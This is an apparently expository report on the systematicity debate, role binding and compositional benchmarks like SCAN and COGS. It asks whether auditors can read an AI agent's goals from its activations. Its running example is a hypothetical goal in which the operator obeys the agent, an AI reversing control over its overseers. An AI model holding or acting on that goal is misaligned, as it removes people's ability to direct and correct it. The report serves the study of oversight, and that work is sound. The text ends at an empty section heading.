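# The systematicity debate and whether a neural network's goals can be read from its representations

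## Relational goals and how networks represent things

The systematicity debate is a dispute in philosophy and cognitive science over whether neural networks can explain why anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain this. The networks of that time were small research models, but networks of the same general kind now write software and carry out instructions. This gives the debate practical importance, because people who build or oversee such a system would like to know its goal before it acts, and one way to find out would be to read the goal from the numbers inside it.

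Many goals are relational, meaning that they concern who stands in what relation to whom. An AI agent might have the goal that *the agent obeys the operator* (the person or company in charge of it), or the goal that *the operator obeys the agent*. Both goals contain the same concepts, so a tool that listed only the concepts active inside the system would return the same list for each. These two goals are the running example below.

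### Units, weights and activation vectors

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that represents its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* compares the units to neurons and the weights to the effects of synapses. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input.

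Language models have units arranged in layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined four models, including the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units each. In that model, a ten-token sentence produces 320 activation vectors, which contain about 1.3 million unlabeled numbers.

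In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, describe the step as a sum, which in simplified notation is

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + u + (b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_k)$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}$ is the activation vector that enters the layer at one token position, and $x_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that leaves it. The term $u$ comes from a block of ordinary units that works on that position alone, and each of the terms $b_1$ to $b_k$ comes from an attention head, a component that fetches information from the current and earlier positions. A transformer combines information largely by adding vectors, which raises the question of whether it also combines concepts just by adding them.

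### Local and distributed representation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two ways that units can represent things. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Distributed representations are useful because similar things can have similar patterns. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the same weight changes raise its estimate that gorillas like onions, without a separate mechanism.

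In a small simulation, they trained a network to give the meanings of 20 three-letter words using 20 shared intermediate units, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one shared unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than deleting a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of some other word. Because no intermediate unit represents just one word, reading such a network requires looking at patterns across units.

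Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, further divides distributed codes into compositional and dense ones, using coloured shapes as an example. A compositional code has units for colours and units for shapes, and represents a red circle by switching on *red* and *circle*. A dense code gives every coloured shape its own pattern over a few units (four on-off units have 16 patterns), and in general no simple sum over those units picks out a colour. Olah much prefers the compositional code for interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, because a person can learn the few colours and shapes instead of every combination.

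The compositional code is easier to read part by part, but with two objects it can fail to represent which parts go together. It switches on *red*, *blue*, *circle* and *square* for a red circle beside a blue square, and the same four units for a blue circle beside a red square. A local code with one unit per coloured shape can distinguish the two scenes, because it switches on a different pair of units for each.

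### Roles, fillers and binding

The relation in the running example is *obeys*. It has two roles, the obeyer and the obeyed. The items that occupy these roles are called fillers.

| Goal | Obeyer | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the operator | agent | operator |
| The operator obeys the agent | operator | agent |

Binding means joining a filler to its role, so that the system represents *agent in the role of obeyer* and does not merely have *agent* and *obeyer* active side by side. (Linguists use "agent" for the doer of any action. Here the word always means the AI system.)

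A noun can keep its role when its position in the sentence changes. "The agent obeys the operator" and "the operator is obeyed by the agent" describe the same state of affairs with the nouns in opposite orders. A code that recorded only which noun came first would wrongly pair the second sentence with "the operator obeys the agent."

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the work on reading networks starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that matters here, an activation vector is a sum of vectors, each standing for one concept. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, formalise it as

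$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad c_i = \mathrm{emb}(C_i)$$

where $C_1$ to $C_n$ are the concepts that the network is representing and $\mathrm{emb}$ assigns each concept its vector. If this were the whole truth, reading a network would come down to finding the concept vectors and checking which of them are in the sum.

Now take a toy network with two units, and let *agent* be (1, 2) and *operator* be (3, 1). The two goals come out as follows:

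- The agent obeys the operator: (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3)
- The operator obeys the agent: (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3)

Including a vector for *obeys* doesn't change this, since it adds the same amount to both sums. Longer vectors don't help either, because the order of addition never affects the sum. Any part of the network that works only from the summed vector receives the same input for both goals and has to treat them alike.

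*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses a weighted version of the sum, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$, in which $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its vector. If the network gave the obeyer double weight, the two sums would differ, at (5, 5) and (7, 4). But the weight already marks how strongly a concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is present. Someone who found *agent* at double strength could not tell whether the agent was the obeyer or just prominent in the text.

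*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that researchers often meant different things by it. On the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction in its activation space. This is false, or at least has good counterexamples, since some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version covers only *some* features, which makes it almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues would prefer each claim to specify a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset.

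A network trained on the board game Othello supports their insistence on the feature. Linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the network's activations, identified black and white discs with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for *mine* and *yours* reached 99% on the same kind of network. The information had been in linear form all along, but under concepts the first probes had not tested. So the formula above leaves much unspecified until someone says what the concepts are, and the role-swap example refutes it only for concepts that correspond to single words.

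### The binding problem

The collapse of two goals into (4, 3) is an instance of the binding problem, which is how a network can keep track of which pieces of information belong together. The problem is older than the systematicity debate. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and neuroscientists have long argued about how the brain handles it. Greff and his colleagues illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, which give the same list of colours and shapes as a green apple and a red pear. Wattenberg and Viégas use the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

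In 1986, Hinton and colleagues wrote that the representation of a whole cannot be the sum of the representations of its parts. They proposed first combining each part's identity with its role, then adding the results. Soon afterwards, Smolensky put forward a general method for doing this, called tensor product binding, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), researchers added an explicit binding operation to their vector codes both because addition loses the arrangement of the parts and because Fodor and Pylyshyn had demanded systematicity.

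Trained systems sometimes fail in this way. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, often assigns attributes to objects so arbitrarily that researchers have called it a bag-of-words model, meaning that it treats a caption as an unordered set of concepts. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) limits this description to comparisons between pictures and text, since CLIP does better within either medium alone. A system can apparently represent the right pairings and still lose them at a later step.

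Denning and colleagues tested language models on something close to the running example. They took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared each with a passive version that kept the roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and with a swapped version ("the author saved the lawyer"). The overall similarity of the activation vectors followed syntax, unlike the judgments of human raters. If the vectors had mainly reflected who did what to whom, the passive version would have been nearer to the original than the swapped one. The researchers also found little sign of role information in any subset of the hidden units, but some attention heads tracked the roles robustly whatever the syntax. The result is weak evidence about current systems, because the four models date from 2018 to 2023 and had learned only to predict words. It is better evidence that similarity over a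 whole vector can miss role information that a particular component carries, so a failure to find roles in one place does not show that the model lacks them.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) also show, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, that networks can solve the problem. They trained ten copies of a small network to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half produces the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies scored 100% on lists absent from their training. The vector must therefore preserve which letter came where, which a plain sum of letter vectors cannot do. This shows that the networks bind letters to positions, but leaves open what form the binding takes.

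An obvious fix is to keep the sum but change the concepts. If the network has one vector for *agent-as-obeyer* and a separate, unrelated one for *agent-as-obeyed*, and likewise for the operator, the two goals generally get different sums. Later sections examine what drawbacks this would have and whether trained networks do it.

### What a reader of goals needs

Reading a system's goals requires knowing which concepts are active, how they are arranged into a proposition (something that can be true or false), and what attitude the system has to that proposition. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having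 a war as a goal. A language model summarising a novel in which a machine rules its owner may well represent *the operator obeys the agent*, correctly bound, without wanting this. This report returns to the problem of telling wanting from representing near the end.

Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dormant ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, active attitudes would be in the activations and dormant ones in the weights, so a method that inspects activations can detect a goal only while it is active.

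Within those limits, researchers can already read some goals. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as it worked through lists of small tasks such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They added up the outputs of 122 attention heads at one token, injected the resulting vector into a separate run of the same model, and prompted it to describe the operation under way. Its plain-language answers matched the original run's next step about 60% of the time when the vector came from the end of the line before the relevant code, and more than 90% when it came from the indentation, three tokens before the code for the step began. Moving the same vector into a program in another language usually made the model carry out the same operation there, so the vector helped cause the action.

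This result is impressive, but it has little bearing on the running example. The tasks were checks, counts and filters on numbers and strings, which don't involve two parties whose roles could be swapped. The grading also accepted descriptions that only partly matched the code. And because the model itself translated the vector, processing it as a whole, an accurate description does not show that one part of the vector meant *check* and another *palindrome*.

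A trained network may represent a relational goal in one of two ways. It may bind fillers to roles in a form that lets an outsider identify the obeyer and the obeyed separately. Or it may hold a blend that steers behaviour well but that nobody can translate part by part. In the first case, an auditor could learn to find the obeyer from harmless sentences about clerks and managers, then use the same method on a goal that no one had thought to test for. With a blend, a method that worked on the harmless sentences might fail on the new goal.

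## The Fodor–Pylyshyn argument from systematicity

In the 1980s, researchers studying the human mind were already arguing about whether a neural network's representations have separate parts. Psychologists had begun to model thinking with small neural networks, an approach called connectionism, and many hoped it would replace the view that the mind computes over symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity that it could not.

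### Classical systems and connectionist networks

The two sides agreed that minds contain representations, states that stand for things in the world, but disagreed about how representations relate to one another. In a connectionist model, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described it, representations are related only by one causing another, whereas in a classical model one representation can also be part of another.

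Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical model by two conditions. First, its complex representations have constituents, and what a complex representation means depends on what its constituents mean and how they fit together. Second, its operations respond to this structure. For example, a simple classical machine might write "P" whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on its tape. It would write "A" when given "A&B" and "C" when given "C&D", without a separate instruction about C or D.

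A network can infer "A" from "A&B" with a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts. The network would run the same way if its designer changed the label, whereas a classical machine behaves differently when someone changes the symbols on its tape. Replacing the single node with a distributed representation does not by itself add constituents, because a constituent must have a meaning of its own, and the physical parts of a pattern over many units need not have one.

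Fodor and Pylyshyn meant the classical claim literally. They held that symbols correspond to physical structures in the brain, that a physical relation between these structures corresponds to one symbol being part of another, and that the structures and their relations cause behaviour. On their view, a system is not classical just because an observer can describe it in symbols.

### Systematicity and three related properties

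Systematicity means that the ability to say or think one thing comes with the ability to say or think related things. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this gap, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the same is true of thought, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They used "punctate" for an imaginary mind with isolated abilities, such as one that could think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

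Productivity is the absence of any upper limit on what someone can think or say. A speaker can always add another clause to "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat." But each person produces only finitely many sentences, so the claim that people have this unlimited capacity involves an idealisation, which leading connectionists rejected. Systematicity needs no such idealisation, since even a mind with only a dozen possible thoughts could have it or lack it. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore set productivity aside and based their argument on systematicity.

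Compositionality means that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to each expression it appears in. "Brown" and "cow" do this in "brown cow", but knowing "kicked" and "bucket" helps little with the idiom "kicked the bucket". Compositionality explains why the linked abilities involve sentences with related meanings, which systematicity alone leaves open. Understanding "John loves the girl" goes along with understanding "the girl loves John", but has no such connection with understanding "quarks are made of gluons".

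Inferential coherence is the same kind of regularity in reasoning. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". If each premise had its own unstructured node, a network could make one inference and not the other, or, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's deliberately absurd example, simplify only the premises it had acquired on a Tuesday.

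### The argument and the dilemma

With *aRb* standing for "*a* bears relation *R* to *b*", the argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think *aRb* can think *bRa*.
2. This is a law-like fact and no accident. A theory of the mind should explain why punctate minds do not occur.
3. A classical architecture explains it. The symbol for *aRb* contains symbols for *a*, *R* and *b*, and a mind that has these and can combine them already has what it needs for *bRa*.
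4. A network whose nodes have only causal connections does not explain it. The presence of a node for *aRb* implies nothing about whether there is a node for *bRa*.
5. The mind is therefore classical at the level of its representations, and a neural network is at best an account of how the brain implements a classical mind.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that an engineer could choose never to give a network a node for *aRb* without also giving it one for *bRa*. They objected that a connectionist would still have to explain why the same pattern holds in nature.

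The same complaint applies to using unrelated vectors for *agent-as-obeyer* and *agent-as-obeyed*. Fodor and Pylyshyn, responding to a similar proposal by Hinton, pointed out that if "John-agent" and "John-patient" (John as the one acted on) are both atomic, they are no more closely related to each other than to "has-a-handle". A network could acquire one without ever acquiring the other. Role-specific vectors therefore solve the binding problem for the goals a network happens to represent, but it is a coincidence if the network can also represent those goals with the roles reversed.

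In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents the result as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with syntax), it is not an alternative to the classical theory. Smolensky tried to avoid both outcomes with vectors that bind fillers to roles, but Fodor and McLaughlin denied that he had succeeded.

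### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, isolate what needs explaining with an imagined population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. If *R* is "obeys", *a* is the agent and *b* is the operator, then *aRb* is the goal that the agent obeys the operator, and *bRa* is the goal with those roles swapped.

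Suppose a theorist proposes that each mind contains a list of the four sentences and does not analyse them into parts. The list produces everything these minds can say, but each sentence could be on it or not. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible lists, and a mind with three sentences fits the theory just as well as a mind with four. If every mind in the population has all four, the theory doesn't explain why.

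A classical theory would instead give each mind two names, one relation and the rule that a sentence is a name, then *R*, then a name. All four sentences follow. Removing any ingredient has these effects:

| Missing ingredient | Sentences that remain |
|---|---|
| None | *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa*, *bRb* |
| The name *a* | *bRb* |
| The name *b* | *aRa* |
| The relation or the rule | None |

None of these losses leaves three sentences, or leaves *aRb* without *bRa*. The difference between the rule and the list grows quickly as names are added. Ten names give 100 sentences and 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists (about 10³⁰), only one of which is complete. Someone who learns an eleventh name gains 21 sentences at once under the classical rule, but would have to add each one separately to a list.

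Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a mind might work from a list, and for so small a language this is probably the most efficient way to build one. A theorist would still need to describe the sentences in terms of names and a relation to state what all the minds have in common. A mind with a complete list would also pass any test of its behaviour, so passing such tests is not enough to answer the challenge. In their view, current networks with general-purpose designs neither behave systematically nor explain why minds are systematic.

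Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues object that, under the usual framing of the debate, any complete representational scheme can explain systematicity, whether or not it is classical. A scheme that covers every state of affairs in a domain covers both *aRb* and *bRa*. They expect the reply that non-classical schemes would be complete only in an unprincipled way, and say that this reply moves the dispute toward less empirical questions. That may be so, but the four-sentence list is itself a complete scheme, and its completeness is what needed explaining.

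### Whether thought is systematic

Johnson (2004) argues in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* that even language is not systematic. If it were, he says, words of the same kind would be interchangeable. But English allows "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", and "the men each read the book" but not "the men every read the book". He thinks the systematicity of thought is at least as doubtful.

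Martínez-Manrique reports McLaughlin's answer in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*. McLaughlin holds that what needs explaining is a set of law-like patterns in people's abilities to think related thoughts, and that such cases are irrelevant to those patterns. This seems right for "put" and "stow". An English speaker who rejects "John put his gear" has no trouble thinking that John put his gear somewhere. A counterexample would threaten the argument only if it were someone who could think *aRb* but not *bRa*.

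Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals are systematic too, but cited no experiments. They said it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. According to Martínez-Manrique, several philosophers have doubted that animals are systematic in this way, and Gomila and colleagues maintain that systematicity comes only with language. But he adds that the systematicity of language users would still need explaining, and that the best available explanation treats language itself as a classical system.

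The philosopher Andy Clark objected that the link between being able to think *aRb* and being able to think *bRa* is part of the concept of thought. On his view, nobody would describe a creature with only isolated abilities as having thoughts. Brian McLaughlin replied in 1993 that this would strengthen the challenge, because every theory of what thoughts are made of would then have to meet it, whatever experiments found.

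Some critics said they did not understand the claim. McLaughlin devoted his 2009 paper to clarifying and defending it, and set aside the attempts to answer the challenge. *Why Are There Failures of Systematicity?* credits him with a formal version, in which a person has one cognitive capacity if and only if they have the structurally related one. Capacities then fall into classes, and a person has either all the capacities in a class or none of them.

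Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, reads the link as a counterfactual: a person would not be able to think that John loves Mary unless they could also think that Mary loves John. This version does not presuppose the classical conclusion, because it does not assume that the thoughts share parts. Some similar thoughts lack the link. A person with no concept of Mary can still think that John loves John, but not that John loves Mary, just as a mind without the name *b* can still think *aRa*.

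Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are. Aizawa therefore suggests that the real challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. This weaker premise looks safe for adult humans, and it is enough for the argument, because such an extensive pattern needs an explanation even if it has exceptions. The claim that all cognition is systematic, in animals as well as people, has much less support.

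### Whether classical systems have to be systematic

A classical mind can also lack systematicity. Aizawa showed this with an example that Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) restate in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversals. The machine is compositional, because its sentences have constituents and their meanings depend on those constituents, but it isn't systematic, because it can represent John's loving Mary without being able to represent Mary's loving John.

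Allowing sentences to contain other sentences does not guarantee systematicity. A machine that can write a sentence *S* and put "not" in front of any sentence can also write "not *S*" and "not not *S*", but that rule does not let it swap the subject and object in *S*. Similarly, a classical AI system could have symbols for *agent*, *operator* and *obeys* and a grammar in which only the agent can be the one that obeys.

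Aizawa takes his standard of explanation from the history of astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model fits this fact only with an added assumption that ties their motion to the Sun's, whereas in Copernicus's model the fact follows from the arrangement of the orbits. Like Ptolemy, a connectionist relies on an added assumption when stipulating that every network with an *aRb* node has a *bRa* node, as does a classicist when stipulating that the grammar treats all names alike. As Phillips (2007) explains in his review *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, Aizawa concluded that neither theory explains systematicity.

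Robert Hadley drew the opposite conclusion from the same symmetry. He argued that both theories explain systematicity because both entail it, given suitable extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replied that entailing a fact is not enough to explain it when the extra assumptions are arbitrary. But Phillips notes Aizawa's warning that philosophers cannot say in general what makes an explanation adequate. They have to argue from historical cases, and explanations of planetary motion may be a poor model for cognitive science.

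Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the classical side by saying that symbolic systems are systematic *by default*. A grammar can have gaps, but it will be more complicated than the one without them. In the four-sentence language, one rule, "name, *R*, name", gives all four sentences. Restricting the first position to *a* leaves *aRa* and *aRb*, but requires dividing the names into two classes. Leaving out only *bRa* requires an explicit exception or two separate rules. A list, by contrast, does not become more complicated when a sentence is left out.

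This restores an advantage to the classical theory, although a smaller one than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Martínez-Manrique similarly concludes that classical models offer the more robust explanation of systematicity, even if their principles do not strictly entail it. But a grammar's simplicity explains the absence of gaps in real minds only if something, such as evolution or learning, favours simple grammars. A connectionist could then reply that learning might also favour networks that use the same machinery for *aRb* and *bRa*.

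Steven Phillips and William Wilson wanted a theory from which systematicity follows without arbitrary assumptions. Their paper *Categorial Compositionality II* (2011) points out that the classical account also arbitrarily assumes that a mind's representations and processes use the same format. If one part of a system puts the relation first, as in "loves John Mary", and another part can only read it at the end, the system fails even though both parts are compositional.

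Their alternative, which Phillips and Wilson (2010) introduced in *Categorial Compositionality*, comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. It relies on universal constructions, which are objects defined by a condition that every competing object must satisfy in exactly one way. A standard example is the product. Let $N$ be the set of names $\{a, b\}$. A product of $N$ with itself is a set $P$ with two maps, $p_1$ and $p_2$, which pick out the first and second name. For every set $Z$ and every pair of maps $f$ and $g$ from $Z$ to $N$, there must be exactly one map $u$ from $Z$ to $P$ such that

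$$p_1 \circ u = f \quad \text{and} \quad p_2 \circ u = g$$

Suppose $P$ lacked the pair $(b, a)$. Let $Z$ have a single element, which $f$ sends to $b$ and $g$ sends to $a$. There would be no suitable $u$, so $P$ would not be a product. If $P$ contained the pair twice, there would be two suitable maps, and $P$ would again not be a product. The definition of a product therefore ensures that $P$ contains each of the four pairs exactly once, without a separate rule against gaps.

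A mind that used products to represent relations could not represent three of the four sentences without the fourth. This identifies a class of systems that must be systematic, which the bare notion of a classical system does not do. It is less clear why human minds or trained networks should belong to that class. In 2016, Phillips and Wilson wrote in *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture* that cognitive scientists had still not agreed on an explanation of systematicity.

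### Whether implementation matters

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that networks are "at best an implementation" but denied that psychologists can therefore ignore them. They argued that this conclusion follows only if the level of symbols is autonomous, meaning that someone could explain thinking at that level without mentioning the machinery underneath.

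One of their counterexamples concerned speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process that lasts less than a second has time for only about a hundred sequential steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that this limit rules out only the absurd idea that brains implement symbols the way electronic computers do. But it also rules out some symbolic procedures. For example, someone could in principle add two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, but this procedure would take a million steps.

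The effects of damage depend on implementation too. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that a classical machine could also spread the contents of each memory register over physical space. Chater and Oaksford answered that spreading is not enough, because a damaged code is useless if the codes are arbitrary. If similar words have similar codes, however, a damaged system will tend to produce a related word. An observer who knew only the symbols and rules could not predict such errors.

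Their example from everyday reasoning is Fred, who walks past the window at nine each morning to buy a newspaper. The inference that he is about to buy one fails if it is Christmas Day, someone is mugging him, or he is already reading *The Times*. A classical rule would have to list unlimited exceptions. A network with distributed representations gets rough defaults without such a list, because what it learns about one thing carries over to similar things, as from chimpanzees to gorillas.

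Chater and Oaksford conceded that connectionist work of this kind was still at an early stage, and the Fred example shows more clearly that rules have a difficulty than that networks can overcome it. Their arguments give reason to doubt that someone who had read all the symbols in a system would know everything relevant to what it will do, though they don't count against the existence of symbols in the mind.

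### What the argument would mean for a reader of goals

If the argument is sound, an auditor's chance of reading an AI system's goals from its representations depends on whether the system is classical. Correct handling of both role-swapped goals would not show that it is, because a system with a complete list would do the same. The auditor also could not assume that the system is systematic, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence concerned people, and a trained network may have gaps in its abilities where people have none.

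In a classical system, the representation of *the agent obeys the operator* would physically contain symbols for the agent, the operator and the relation. The same symbols would occur in a different arrangement in *the operator obeys the agent*, and the arrangement would help cause the system's behaviour. The symbols might be spread over thousands of units and very hard to locate, but an auditor who had learned to recognise them and their arrangement could read unfamiliar goals part by part.

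The representations in a non-classical network need not have parts. The state that an auditor labels "the agent obeys the operator" might be like the node labelled "A&B", which has structure only in its label. The auditor could detect that state reliably and still not know what the state for the reverse goal looked like, or whether the network had one.

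## Systematic behaviour and structured representation

An auditor who cannot read a network's activations can still observe its behaviour. Suppose a network has learned from "the clerk obeys the manager" and then responds correctly to "the manager obeys the clerk", a sentence that was not in its training data. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) warn against concluding from this that the network has separate representations of the clerk, the manager and the relation, and has rearranged them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most of the tests researchers now run in response measure behaviour.

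A system has behavioural systematicity if it deals correctly with new combinations of familiar items. It has representational systematicity if its internal states for those combinations share reusable parts. Psychologists have long had trouble inferring the second from the first. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Researchers took success as evidence that the animal could reason about sameness, until others found that some animals were only reacting to how much variety each set contained. Failure can also mislead, because a young child who doesn't reach for a hidden toy may know it is there but not want it.

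### Hadley's degrees of systematicity

A network's success on test sentences is stronger evidence of systematicity when those sentences differ more from the ones it was trained on. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three degrees of systematicity by comparing what a network can handle with what was in its training data.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
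|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations, when training has shown every word in every position it can occupy | "Mary loves John", after "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John" |
| Quasi | Also new sentences with a clause inside, if each word in the clause has held the same position in a simple sentence | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", after "Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | Words in positions where training never put them | "The operator obeys the agent", when "agent" has only ever been a subject |

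Hadley argued that people show strong systematicity. A child at the zoo who learns a word from "look at the otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. Swapping the roles in a goal tests for strong systematicity only if one of the nouns is new to its position. A language model's training text contains "agent" and "operator" many times as both subjects and objects, so the swap requires only weak systematicity.

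A high score can also come from a weak test. In 1990, St. John and McClelland trained a network to give the meanings of simple active and passive sentences built from 10 nouns and 10 verbs. The training set contained 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences, and the network interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. Hadley pointed out that each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training could have omitted a noun from a position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held back. That practically never happens if the selection is random, so the network had almost certainly seen every word in every position it could fill.

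Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, went further and argued that the usual networks of the time could not be strongly systematic at all. Applied to the running example, the argument concerns a network that receives a vector $r$ for a relation and a vector $q$ for a question. Let $r_1$ stand for *the agent obeys the operator* and $r_2$ for *the operator obeys the agent*, and let $q_1$ ask who obeys and $q_2$ ask whom they obey. One unit inside the network should switch on exactly when the answer is "agent". It adds up its weighted inputs, with weights $w$ and $v$ and a constant $b$, and switches on if the total is above zero. It therefore has to satisfy

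$$w \cdot q_1 + v \cdot r_1 + b > 0, \qquad w \cdot q_2 + v \cdot r_1 + b < 0$$

$$w \cdot q_1 + v \cdot r_2 + b < 0, \qquad w \cdot q_2 + v \cdot r_2 + b > 0$$

Subtracting within the first line gives $w \cdot (q_1 - q_2) > 0$, and subtracting within the second gives $w \cdot (q_1 - q_2) < 0$. No weights can satisfy both inequalities, so the network needs two units, one for the agent as obeyer and one for the agent as obeyed. Training can set the second unit only with examples in which someone obeys the agent, and a network without such examples has no basis for getting the new sentence right. The proof covers networks that combine their inputs by addition, and Phillips excluded networks that multiply them. Transformer attention heads multiply activations together, so the result does not carry over to current language models.

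### SCAN and COGS

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni released SCAN, which became a standard behavioural test. It consists of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. Researchers train a network on some of the commands and test it on the rest. They can choose the test commands at random, choose those with the longest action sequences, or choose those that combine other words with a word the network saw only by itself in training. In the third case, a network might be trained on "run" and "look twice and jump", then tested on "run twice and jump".

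Networks of that period learned their training commands well but "failed catastrophically" on systematic recombinations, in the words of *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). The random version was much easier, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that it tests only weak systematicity. Even with 98% of the commands held back, each test command without an "and" had appeared in training about eight times on average, presumably as half of a longer command. They also cite Bastings and colleagues (2018), who argued that simple modelling tricks can produce good SCAN scores without structured representations.

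Variety in the training data also matters. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes networks trained on between 4% and 80% of the distinct SCAN commands, always with 100,000 training examples. Networks trained on fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations. Within a network, accuracy was generally lower on commands whose features interfered more with one another in its internal encoding. Behaviour therefore gives some information about representation, at least in small networks whose training data the researchers control.

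COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, is closer to the question of who did what to whom. A network must turn an English sentence into a logical formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the example "A hedgehog ate the cake", whose formula contains an eating event and separate entries for the eater and the thing eaten. The test sentences differ from the training sentences in set ways, such as using a noun as object instead of subject, making an active verb passive or nesting clauses more deeply. Transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the changed ones. McCoy and colleagues recount that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

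In 2023, Wu and colleagues revised the COGS formulas without altering their meaning, for instance by removing irrelevant symbols and changing how the variables were numbered. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures. Some of the original errors must therefore have come from the notation, so a low score on COGS alone cannot show that a network lacks reusable parts.

Other researchers looked for ways to raise the scores. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that several methods reach near-perfect accuracy on SCAN and COGS, but need either extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

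### Training a network to be systematic

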